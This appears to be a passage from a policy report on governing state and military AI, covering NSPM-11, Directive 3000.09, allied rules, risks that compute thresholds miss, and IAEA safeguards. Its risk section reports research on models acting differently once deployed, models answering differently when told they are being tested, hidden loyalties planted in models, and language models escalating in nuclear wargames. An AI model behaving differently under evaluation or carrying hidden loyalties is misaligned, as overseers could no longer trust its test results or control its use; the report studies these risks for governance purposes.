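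An agency's chief AI officer could waive the conditions in writing, for instance if following them would seriously impede critical operations. The officer who granted a waiver and the office that reviewed the system were both part of the agency that wanted to use it.

### NSPM-11

NSM-25 lasted a little over 19 months. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded it along with "associated guidance", which also ended the framework. It attributes the slow adoption of AI to "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed.

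Section 2 of NSPM-11 sets out four policies, which it calls pillars:

- **Adoption.** Agencies should remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the most advanced models without delay.
- **Adaptation.** They should start from commercial or open-source technology. They may customise it or develop their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product.
- **Assurance.** Systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test them. This pillar also contains the rule against suppliers disabling a deployed model.
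- **Accountability.** Agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance. Commanders and agency heads remain responsible.

The accountability pillar is much shorter than the old list of prohibited uses. It adds little to existing law on surveillance, because it bars only what is already unauthorised or unlawful. The public text also has no equivalent of the old rule on nuclear decisions. The privacy group EPIC's comment *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

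The critics may have been too quick to conclude that the guardrails are gone, since NSPM-11 leaves most of the detail to later documents. Section 3 orders a new governance policy for national security systems and asks its drafters to follow, as far as is appropriate, the civilian rules in M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office. M-25-21 keeps a category of high-impact AI that requires tests, impact assessments and human oversight, but allows waivers. If the drafters copied it closely, much of the 2024 structure would return.

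The table lists the documents that matter most for oversight. The deadlines follow from the memorandum's date, 5 June 2026.

| Document | Who must produce it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Update of Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, with a review every year | Defense secretary | 90 days, 3 September |
| Governance policy for AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the budget office | 90 days, 3 September |
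| Classified annex | Not stated | 90 days, 3 September |
| Joint strategy for risk management, with baseline security practices | Defense secretary, director of national intelligence, NSA director | 120 days, 3 October |
| Standard methods for testing and verifying AI | Defense secretary (through the NSA) and director of national intelligence | 120 days, 3 October |

Sections 4 and 5 mostly concern AI adoption. The roadmap for high-security computing sites, which also had to include an AI test range, was due within 90 days. Within 120 days, agencies had to speed up purchasing from several vendors, start sharing data and models, write a training curriculum and begin building a reserve of outside AI experts. Under Section 7, the memorandum gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, a standard clause in such documents.

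### What had appeared by December 2026

None of the five documents in the table seems to have become public by early December. The Pentagon's website still carried the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, three months after the deadline for its replacement. The update had been pending in late July, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026).

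The agencies may still have met some of the deadlines. The annex is meant to be secret. The memorandum required officials to submit the risk strategy and the testing methods to the White House for review before any publication, and it lets them classify the testing methods. But it told Hegseth to "issue" the weapons directive, and every earlier version of that directive was public.

The Pentagon has been preparing to use more autonomous weapons. A memo that Vincent obtained gave the team setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command until 4 December to send implementation guidance to the armed forces. The only public rules on autonomy at that point were nearly four years old.

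### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The updated version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

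US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and it does not require a person to approve each strike. A commander could exercise judgment by deciding where and when to release a drone, and what type of vehicle it may attack. The weapon must then stay within the intended time and area, and break off or ask for instructions if it can't.

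Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before the armed forces put the weapon into use, the vice chairman and the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition check that realistic tests have shown how it performs against an enemy who tries to fool it.

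The directive also covers retraining, though loosely. A new version of an approved weapon needs fresh approval if its algorithms, targets or surroundings differ so substantially that they fall outside the original approval. Engineers who keep retraining a drone's recognition model would have to judge when their changes have become that substantial. The directive requires tests to show that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon to correct unintended behaviour, and such a correction could itself lead to a new review.

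Breaking Defense, a trade news site, quoted Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the 2023 update, as saying that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Horowitz called the update "not a major policy change".

### Where the directive stops

Under the directive, if an operator picks out one tank on a screen and a drone follows it after losing the radio link, the drone is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. If the operator sends the same drone to attack any tank of a certain model, it is autonomous and needs both reviews, because a type of target is not a "specific target group." A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles under a sailor's supervision is also autonomous, but defensive systems of that kind are exempt from review.

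The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, so a model trained to break into another country's networks would need neither of the two approvals. It also excludes unarmed platforms and any system that is not a weapon. Software that suggests targets to an officer is at most part of a semi-autonomous weapon, since the directive lists "cuing potential targets to operators" among the functions such a weapon may automate. Project Maven could therefore change how armed forces choose thousands of targets without going to the senior reviewers.

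*Defining Autonomy*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends closing this gap by treating the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to hitting it, as a weapon system. Just Security, an online journal of security law, also notes that autonomous weapons are only one category of military AI that may affect civilians. The CSIS proposal is sound in principle, because an officer who has seconds to accept a computer's suggestion may add little judgment. But it would bring so much software under review that three senior officials could not examine it properly, and the Pentagon would have to delegate most of the work.

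The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, even for weapons that clearly fall under the directive. The directive sets no time limit on waivers.

Nobody outside the government knows how the rewrite will turn out. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) warned clients that it could radically change the American approach to AI in warfare. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks. He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, and pointed out that an accident could lead host countries to restrict American bases or overflights. An adversary might therefore try to cause an accident by manipulating a system the Pentagon had fielded in haste.

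### The Super Intelligence Office

The directive gives some of its checking duties to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Officer, who monitors AI in weapons and issues guidance on how to test it. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in official documents, websites and job titles, and the Pentagon renamed the Chief Digital and AI Office the Super Intelligence Office. The order doesn't change existing AI regulations, and the new name doesn't mean that the office has systems more intelligent than people.

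The public lost more information when the office redesigned its website. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the site no longer gave basic details of the office's priorities and structure. Its leadership page listed only Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, and a principal deputy. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was in charge of the Maven Smart System, the software platform for command and intelligence analysis that grew out of Project Maven. An anonymous source said that the previous director had left and that several other senior posts were vacant.

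The office used to publish this information, and without it a member of Congress or an officer who finds a fault in Maven may have trouble working out who is responsible for the system. It may be missing because reorganisations often leave websites out of date, and Stanley promised in the announcement that existing programmes would continue without interruption.

### Britain, NATO and China

Britain's Ministry of Defence published Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. The directive is mandatory for the ministry's staff and the armed forces, and applies to AI generally, including software that is not part of a weapon. Senior officers in each part of the ministry are responsible for that part's AI. Project teams must assess ethical risks and send the more serious ones to higher officials for approval. The rules cover planning, choosing training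 data, building the model, testing, use and retirement.

JSP 936 implements five principles from 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. The ministry's policy that year also ruled out weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as flexible as the American one. As a party to the First Additional Protocol, Britain must also review the legality of new weapons.

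NATO defence ministers adopted six principles for allies' military AI in October 2021. Systems should be lawful, accountable, explainable, reliable and governable, and developers should reduce bias. "Governable" means, among other things, that people can switch a system off if it behaves in unintended ways. In 2022 the ministers set up a review board of national experts, which began work on a certification standard. The principles are a political commitment, and NATO cannot punish an ally that ignores them.

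China has published diplomatic positions on military AI, but no counterpart to Directive 3000.09. In a 2021 paper, it urged states to be prudent about military AI and to keep weapons under human control. Its 2022 paper for the Geneva talks described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human intervention throughout their operation, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate in killing, and able to develop beyond human expectations through learning. If a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable, almost none would, since an off switch alone would exempt it. The PLA presumably has internal rules for testing and approving weapons, but outsiders can't tell what these rules require of AI.

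### Five tests

The table compares these rules as possible substitutes for outside regulation. "Results" means findings about actual systems, not the rules themselves, several of which are public.

| Rules | Cover training? | Independent checker? | Results public? | Can outsiders enforce them? | Can one signature revoke them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSM-25 framework, until June 2026 | Mostly use | No, an office in the same agency | Mostly not | No | Yes, and one did |
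| NSPM-11 | Unclear until the testing methods are public | None in the public text | No requirement | No | Yes |
| Directive 3000.09 | Weapons only | No | No | No | Yes |
| JSP 936 | Yes | Not outside the ministry | No | No | In effect, yes |
| NATO principles | In general terms | No | No | No | No, the allies decide together |
| China's published positions | No | None known | No | No | Unknown |

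Unlike compute rules, American agencies' internal rules mostly apply after a model has been trained. NSPM-11 allows agencies to develop their own AI, but its public text doesn't require them to evaluate models above a certain size or tell another office when they begin a large training run. The first review under Directive 3000.09 would cover a drone's recognition model but not a general-purpose model, which is not itself a weapon. Britain's JSP 936 comes closest to a compute rule, but it sorts projects by ethical risk, so a very large model with a harmless purpose, such as translation, might get little scrutiny.

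The officials who approve autonomous weapons all serve under the defense secretary, who wants the armed forces to adopt AI faster. Their advisers are federal employees or serving officers. The Pentagon's most independent check is the director of operational test and evaluation, a post Congress created in 1983 to get honest test results. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

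Outsiders can't judge how strict the weapons reviews are. In 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon (DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). The department was still "largely unforthcoming" in June 2026 (DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). It has therefore not shown whether the reviewers have ever rejected a weapon. A review that never rejects anything might still improve designs, because engineers prepare for it, but outsiders can't check that either.

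There is direct evidence only on how easily these rules can be revoked. A single line in NSPM-11 ended every prohibition and inventory in the 2024 framework, and the replacement policy was still not public six months later. NATO's principles are harder to withdraw because the allies decide by consensus, but each ally can still ignore them.

### Is self-regulation enough?

Defenders of internal rules first cite the chain of command, which NSPM-11 describes as running from the democratic process through civilian and military leaders to the people who carry out a mission. A commander who misuses a weapon can lose their post or face a court martial, which are heavier penalties than the fines in most AI laws. Armed forces can also demand more of their members than a regulator can of a company, including obedience, training and constant supervision.

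Enforcement through the chain of command works well when someone disobeys a rule, but less well when the rule is too weak or when the people at the top want the risky system, because nobody in the chain can overrule them. It also assumes that a commander understands what the software will do. A court martial can hardly convict an officer for trusting a targeting model that senior officials had approved.

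Inspectors general provide some independent oversight. The Pentagon's inspector general can investigate waste, abuse and broken rules, and publishes many of its reports. But the defense secretary may block an inquiry to protect national security, and must then inform Congress. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen others. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials.

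Defenders' strongest argument against publishing reviews is that an enemy who learned which tests a drone had failed would know how to defeat it. An outside reviewer with security clearance could still check such systems. The United States has this kind of oversight for nuclear work, but nothing similar exists for military AI. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency whose staff inspect weapons plants and laboratories, including Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. The board cannot give orders, but it publishes its safety recommendations and the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject them, which makes it embarrassing to ignore a danger.

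Congress controls funding and can see classified programmes through its armed services and intelligence committees. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law. The bill would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and that the Pentagon keep records of how it selected targets. It would also create a database of failures and near misses, and ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It omits a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reported in July that members of both parties had backed another bill to put human oversight into federal law.

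A statute would pass the revocation test because a new defense secretary could not cancel it. It would do less for independence, since the Senate text keeps the Pentagon's own review process and relies on the test office that the budget request would shrink. The House committee's version mainly tells the Pentagon to update the directive itself. In summer, the Arms Control Association thought the Senate rules faced an uncertain path through Congress. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, a 22 October piece from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, still asked lawmakers to put strong safeguards in the bill.

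Congress also has trouble following up on its own laws. An earlier defence bill created a steering committee on advanced AI inside the Pentagon but gave it no staff or budget. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, warned that the committee's busy senior members might pass the work to subordinates with less authority, who could then write a report that meets Congress's requirements but puts off the difficult disagreements.

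## Which risks from state and military AI escape compute rules?

Suppose every government lifted its exclusions. An army or intelligence agency that trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP would have to notify a regulator, test the model for dangerous abilities, protect its weights and report accidents, as companies in the EU must. It would also have to declare its largest clusters. Suppose too that officials complied, and that the regulator had the clearance and independence to act on their reports. No country is close to this, and the United States has no federal threshold to extend. Any risk that still escaped the rules would do so because they use training compute as the trigger, not because of the exclusions.

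| Risk | Would the rule reach it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Secret frontier training run that ends in loss of control | Yes, if the state reports it | The run would far exceed the threshold, and the duties fit the danger |
| Theft or leakage of a state's model | In part | Security duties would protect large models but not small specialised ones |
| Small group using state AI to seize or keep power | In part | An outside office would learn of large models, but the danger depends on who commands them |
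| Racing between states that can't see each other's programmes | In part | Compulsory tests would slow a hasty programme, but reports would go to the state's own regulator |
| Escalation in a crisis through AI advice | No | A model's advice depends heavily on its instructions, settings and later training |
| Weapons that recognise targets | No | Their models are small enough to run on a drone |
| Adapting an existing model | No | Fine-tuning takes a tiny fraction of the original compute |

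### A secret training run

A state could train a very capable general-purpose model at a closed site without noticing that the model pursued aims nobody had given it. Training rewards outputs that score well, and a model can score well in tests but act differently once it has real tools. Outside researchers and customers sometimes notice such behaviour in a commercial model, but few outsiders see a classified one, and its testers usually work for the organisation that wants it.

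Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, regard loss of control as the default outcome if anyone soon builds AI that far surpasses people at every strategically important task. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier development, and many AI researchers think the danger is much smaller. Barnett and Scher give the risk the same high rating whether the US government runs a national project to win the AI race or lightly regulated companies keep competing. On their ratings, a state's model is no more likely to escape control than a company's. Secrecy around a state project would still leave fewer people able to notice a loss of control in time.

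No public evidence shows that any state has secretly trained a frontier model. A training run on the El Capitan supercomputer could pass the civilian thresholds, but the largest commercial runs probably use more than ten times the compute it could supply in 90 days. A government using that machine alone would mostly reproduce abilities that companies had already found and tested. The danger would be greater if a government absorbed the companies' own projects, a possibility that Barnett and Scher raise for the United States.

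A state could also conceal a training run just over the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP much more easily than one at the commercial frontier. Ten thousand H100s at 35% of peak speed would perform 10^25 FLOP in about 33 days. If they drew as much power per chip as xAI's Colossus, the site would need 15 megawatts, which is ordinary for a data centre. A 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP would need about 370,000 of those chips and 550 megawatts. Newer chips would use less power, but a site on that scale would still be hard to hide from satellites.

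If the exclusions were removed, the rule would cover both runs, but the regulator would still depend on the state to report them. A government that hid a run would be breaking the law, which is usually not the case today. An engineer or member of parliament who learned of the run would then at least have legal grounds to object.

### Stolen models

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the benefit of the training run without crossing any training threshold. Closed networks keep outsiders out, but they do less to stop people who already have access. Edward Snowden, a contractor, copied many classified files from inside the NSA before leaking them in 2013. The agency also lost hacking tools in the Shadow Brokers case.

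Without the exclusions, a state would have to secure its largest models. But a foreign intelligence service, the most likely thief, might still be able to steal a military model that met the EU code's civilian standard.

Smaller models would fall outside the rule. An agency might use a few hundred chip-hours to fine-tune a public model on software flaws it had kept secret. Most of that model's value to a thief would come from the agency's data, so the compute used would be a poor measure of the harm a theft would do.

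### Seizing power, or keeping it

Anyone who seizes a state today needs soldiers to obey and officials to keep the government running, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991 Soviet units declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Gorbachev collapsed within three days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the soldiers' and officials' work.

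They describe three ways to seize power with AI. Leaders could build an AI workforce that obeys them personally. An insider could give a model a hidden loyalty, which would spread through government as agencies adopted the model. Or a few people could keep the strongest systems for themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons against opponents without comparable systems. The researchers think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. Their argument depends on AI surpassing the best human experts at planning, hacking and weapons design.

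*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that concentrated power alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts it has to explain why the usual means of correction would fail. Davidson and colleagues' explanation is that coup plotters would no longer need the people who normally refuse to cooperate. But nobody knows whether AI could replace enough of those people, and no coup has tested the idea.

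The evidence is firmer that AI could help rulers keep power they already have. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) finds that AI sharply reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance, but stresses that AI does not create authoritarian practices. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people in 1989 to watch a population of 16 million. If each of them sent or received 2,000 tokens of text a day, a model with 70 billion weights could read all of it on about 150 H100s. A government could download the model, so no training threshold would apply, and 150 chips are far too few to be a reportable cluster.

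Lifting the exclusions would help more against a plot that relied on a new frontier model. An outside office would know that the model existed and could ask who controlled it. Its testers could also look for hidden loyalties, though a careful insider might defeat the tests. The rule would be useless if the office answered to the plotter. Davidson and colleagues also propose safeguards that do not depend on compute. They recommend that military systems refuse to help with a coup, that auditors search for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions share access to the strongest models. By contrast, the Pentagon has requested a model with "minimal refusal rates".

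### Racing without seeing the rival

A government that can't see a rival's programme has to guess how advanced it is. If it guesses high, it will spend more and may put a system into service before testing it properly. The United States guessed high in the late 1950s, when some forecasts were that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles. In September 1961, American intelligence estimated, partly from satellite photographs, that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers.

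Better information does not always prevent an arms buildup. In this episode, Washington went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles anyway. Seeing a rival succeed can also start a race, as happened when the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957. Secrecy is therefore one of several causes of racing, and nobody has measured how much it contributes to the competition in AI.

Visibility matters most if states come to rely on threats. Barnett and Scher consider a scenario where governments hold back their AI projects because rivals threaten to sabotage any that get too far ahead. They think this could stay stable only if each side could see and sabotage the other's projects. Both are probably possible now, because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips. But security would have to keep out terrorists while still letting rival states in, so a government that protected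 its model perfectly against theft would also prevent its rival from seeing the project.

A compute rule without exclusions would help if it required the army to finish certain tests before using a model, because commanders could not then skip them to catch up with a rival. But the army would report to its own country's regulator, and the rival would not see the reports unless the two governments exchanged them.

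### Advice in a crisis

In a crisis, an officer with little time might ask a language model for options and accept a more forceful one than a human adviser would have suggested. The other side's officers might be doing the same. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a model could still shape the options those people are given. There is no public proof that a language model's advice has escalated a real crisis, so the evidence for this risk comes from simulations.

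In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had a language model play eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days. Each nation could choose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models in simulations that began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack, and ran each combination ten times. All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly later. Nuclear strikes made up at most about 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never chose one. Rivera and colleagues called the work a proof of concept. They had given some nations conflicting goals, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

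Elbaum and Panter (2025) replied in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, rerunning the peaceful scenario with a small model from Mistral. Reducing the randomness of its answers almost to zero cut the average escalation score by 48%. Telling it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57% and ended nuclear strikes. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature. They tested only one model and did not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their goals. The de-escalation instruction was under 50 words, so a similarly short one can presumably make a model more aggressive.

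The most alarming results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers, loosely based on those of the early Cold War, in 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move and announced an intention. It then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and could depart from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time.

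Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent. After one side made a nuclear move, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases a rule that simulated accidents raised GPT-5.2's choice to that level.

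The game's design explains some of this. Territory went to the side that escalated more, so a model trying to win had a reason to escalate. Payne also counted every move at or above tactical use on the ladder, including threats of a strategic strike, so some of the 95% may have involved only threats. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all the findings.

A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less nuclear use. It gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios that named real countries, and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. The team came from CSIS and from Scale AI, which sells AI to the Pentagon. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of answers, but nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

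Part of the gap between the two studies comes from the number of choices in each of Payne's games. The games averaged about 16 turns with two players, so even a 2% chance of a strike at each choice would produce at least one strike in nearly half of them. The territory rule probably explains much of the rest of the gap.

For anyone relying on such advice, its inconsistency is more worrying. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' actual doctrines. The benchmark used single questions in English and had no human answers for comparison, and Payne's games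 had no human players. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US-China wargame by Lamparth and colleagues in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

The language a model reasons in can change its advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country whose opponent could not retaliate. When that country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. When the English prompt also specified the language of reasoning, it launched in 93% of runs if told to reason in English and 37% if told to reason in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language. The rules guaranteed victory after a launch and never mentioned civilians, so the launch rates are weak evidence about a real war. The differences between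 languages are more informative because the scenario stayed the same.

In Rivera and colleagues' simulations, models' use of nuclear strikes did not closely follow their training compute. The version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear strikes in about 7% of its actions, while the released GPT-4 never did. The two versions share nearly all their training compute, which Epoch AI estimates at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Llama-2-Chat, which also chose nuclear strikes, took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. A threshold at 10^25 FLOP would have covered both the most cautious and the most violent models in the study but missed Llama-2-Chat.

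A regulator could respond by testing every model meant for crisis advice, however small, but the tests may mislead. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war in 32 scenarios. When one added sentence told them they were being tested for alignment with human values, all 20 became less willing, and the average answer fell from 21 to 7 on a scale of 100. Real tests seldom state their purpose so openly, and rating willingness on a scale is very different from giving operational advice, but a model that passes an official test may still advise differently in a command post.

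*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no current method can verify that an advanced model will not make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. For now, armed forces can more easily control how they use a model's advice than verify the model itself, for instance by asking it the same question several times and showing commanders where the answers differ.

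### The case that the gap is small

Defenders of the exclusions can accept most of this and still think the exclusions do little harm, because companies own most of the hardware and a rule for companies would cover nearly all the machines that could train new models. The ownership figures support this argument for frontier training today, but they would change quickly if a government requisitioned a commercial cluster. The argument also doesn't address surveillance, which could run on 150 chips.

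Armed forces also buy far more general-purpose AI than they build. The evidence for buying is strong. GenAI.mil runs on commercial models, and the PLA asks its suppliers for DeepSeek. A model sold to the public in Europe must meet the EU's requirements, whichever armies also use it. But civilian tests don't fully protect armies, because the military version may have different instructions or refuse less, and no outside regulator has to test it. Crisis advice also isn't among the four risks that the EU's code requires developers to assess in every case.

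A secure government site may be safer than a commercial one, but this is unproven. Barnett and Scher list central safeguards and limited spread of the technology among the advantages of a national project. They rate the risk of misuse by terrorists and other rogue actors as low under a national project and high under lightly regulated companies. But they rate the risks of war and authoritarian lock-in as high under a national project and medium under the companies. These ratings are two analysts' judgements, and no public study compares how often government and commercial sites lose their secrets. The NSA's record, including the test in which Mythos 5 got into almost all its systems, is a reason to doubt that government sites are more secure.

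The last argument is that a country that binds only its own army gives its rivals an advantage. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that this fear makes policymakers reluctant to regulate alone. The fear is reasonable for a ban, since an army that gives up a weapon its enemy keeps can lose a battle. It is a much weaker objection to a duty to test large models and guard their weights, because these measures mainly protect the state that takes them, whatever its rivals do.

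Such a duty would take time and skilled staff, and would carry some risk of leaks from the reviewing office. No government seems to have published an estimate of these burdens. For comparison, the June 2026 executive order gives the US government up to 30 days with a company's new model before other trusted partners receive it. A month's delay could matter in a war, but it matters little in a programme that takes years. The rule could let a defence minister postpone the review in an emergency, provided that the postponement had a time limit. Directive 3000.09 already allows postponement for autonomous weapons, but it sets no such limit.

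## How did nuclear safeguards separate civilian from military material, and does the method fit computing power?

Even if a domestic compute rule covered the military, an army would report to its own government and rival states would learn nothing. Nuclear safeguards are the best-known system in which states report to an outside body. Governments declare uranium and plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organisation linked to the UN, and its inspectors check the declarations. But safeguards mostly cover civilian material, because the governments that wrote the rules excluded most military material.

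### Counting plutonium

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 lets five states keep nuclear weapons because they had tested one before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire any and accepts safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is the template for the safeguards agreements. A state first declares all the material that comes under safeguards, by sending the IAEA a list within 30 days of the end of the month in which its agreement takes effect. It also describes the design of each plant, before any material arrives if the plant is new.

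Plant operators then keep accounts, much as a bank does. They divide a plant into zones and record what enters and leaves each one, and the state reports every change to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month. From time to time the operators also measure what is physically there. For each zone the calculation is:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

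The amount that seems to be missing is rarely zero, because plants handle powders and liquids that nobody can measure exactly. A large reprocessing plant might extract eight tonnes of plutonium a year from used reactor fuel. If its measurements were off by 1%, 80 kilograms could seem to be missing when nobody had taken any, or a thief could take that much without anyone being sure.

Inspectors compare the accounts with the plant's records and take their own measurements. They also seal containers and install cameras, so they don't have to remeasure everything on each visit. On routine inspections they may go only to agreed points in the plant. If the state's explanations are inadequate, the agency can ask for a special inspection of other places. It normally needs the state's agreement, though its governing board can demand urgent action.

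The agency measures missing material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, makes up 0.7% of natural uranium and at least 20% of highly enriched uranium. The 80 kilograms of plutonium at the reprocessing plant would be ten significant quantities.

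How often inspectors need to visit depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. The IAEA's safeguards glossary estimates this would take 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in used fuel, and 3 to 12 months for uranium enriched to less than 20%.

These figures depend on money as well as physics. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Energy Department uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often. The agency is chronically short of funds, so any change would start a political fight among its members.

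Accounting also covers only material that a state has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT member with a safeguards agreement, had been running a nuclear weapons programme at sites it had never reported. In response, the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997. States that accept it give the agency more information and wider access, so inspectors can look for undeclared material as well as check declared stocks.

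### The submarine exception

The NPT bans nuclear weapons but not every military use of nuclear material. Paragraph 14 of the model agreement therefore lets a state take material out of safeguards to fuel a submarine reactor, which is military but not a weapon. The state must notify the agency, promise not to make explosives with the material, and keep the agency informed of its total quantity and composition. Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The state and the agency agree on timing, procedures and reporting, but the agency has no power to approve the military activity and no right to classified information about it.

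No state has yet used paragraph 14. Australia will probably be the first, under AUKUS, a 2021 pact through which the United States and Britain are helping it acquire eight nuclear-powered submarines. The partners may transfer nuclear material and equipment only once an arrangement is in place, and talks were still under way in June, according to the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna's *Agenda item 11* (2026). South Korea told the IAEA in September that it wanted similar talks, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026).

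China has led the opposition to AUKUS. Objections that the IAEA circulated in 2025 describe the deal as an unprecedented transfer of weapon-grade uranium, outside safeguards, to a state without nuclear weapons. The concern is reasonable given the quantities. Analysts outside government estimate that one AUKUS submarine would carry at least 200 kilograms of fuel, which is over seven significant quantities. The fuel would spend months at sea, where no inspector could reach it.

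The AUKUS partners have the better legal case. In September, Britain replied on behalf of all three that the NPT's drafters had foreseen naval reactors and that the treaty allows transfers at any enrichment level if the material is not for weapons (Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office, *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners*, 2026). Australia is also to receive sealed reactors that never need refuelling, and it has no plant that could process the fuel. The partners promise that the IAEA will be able to confirm, at every stage of a submarine's life, that nobody has diverted material, but outsiders can't judge that promise until they see the arrangement.

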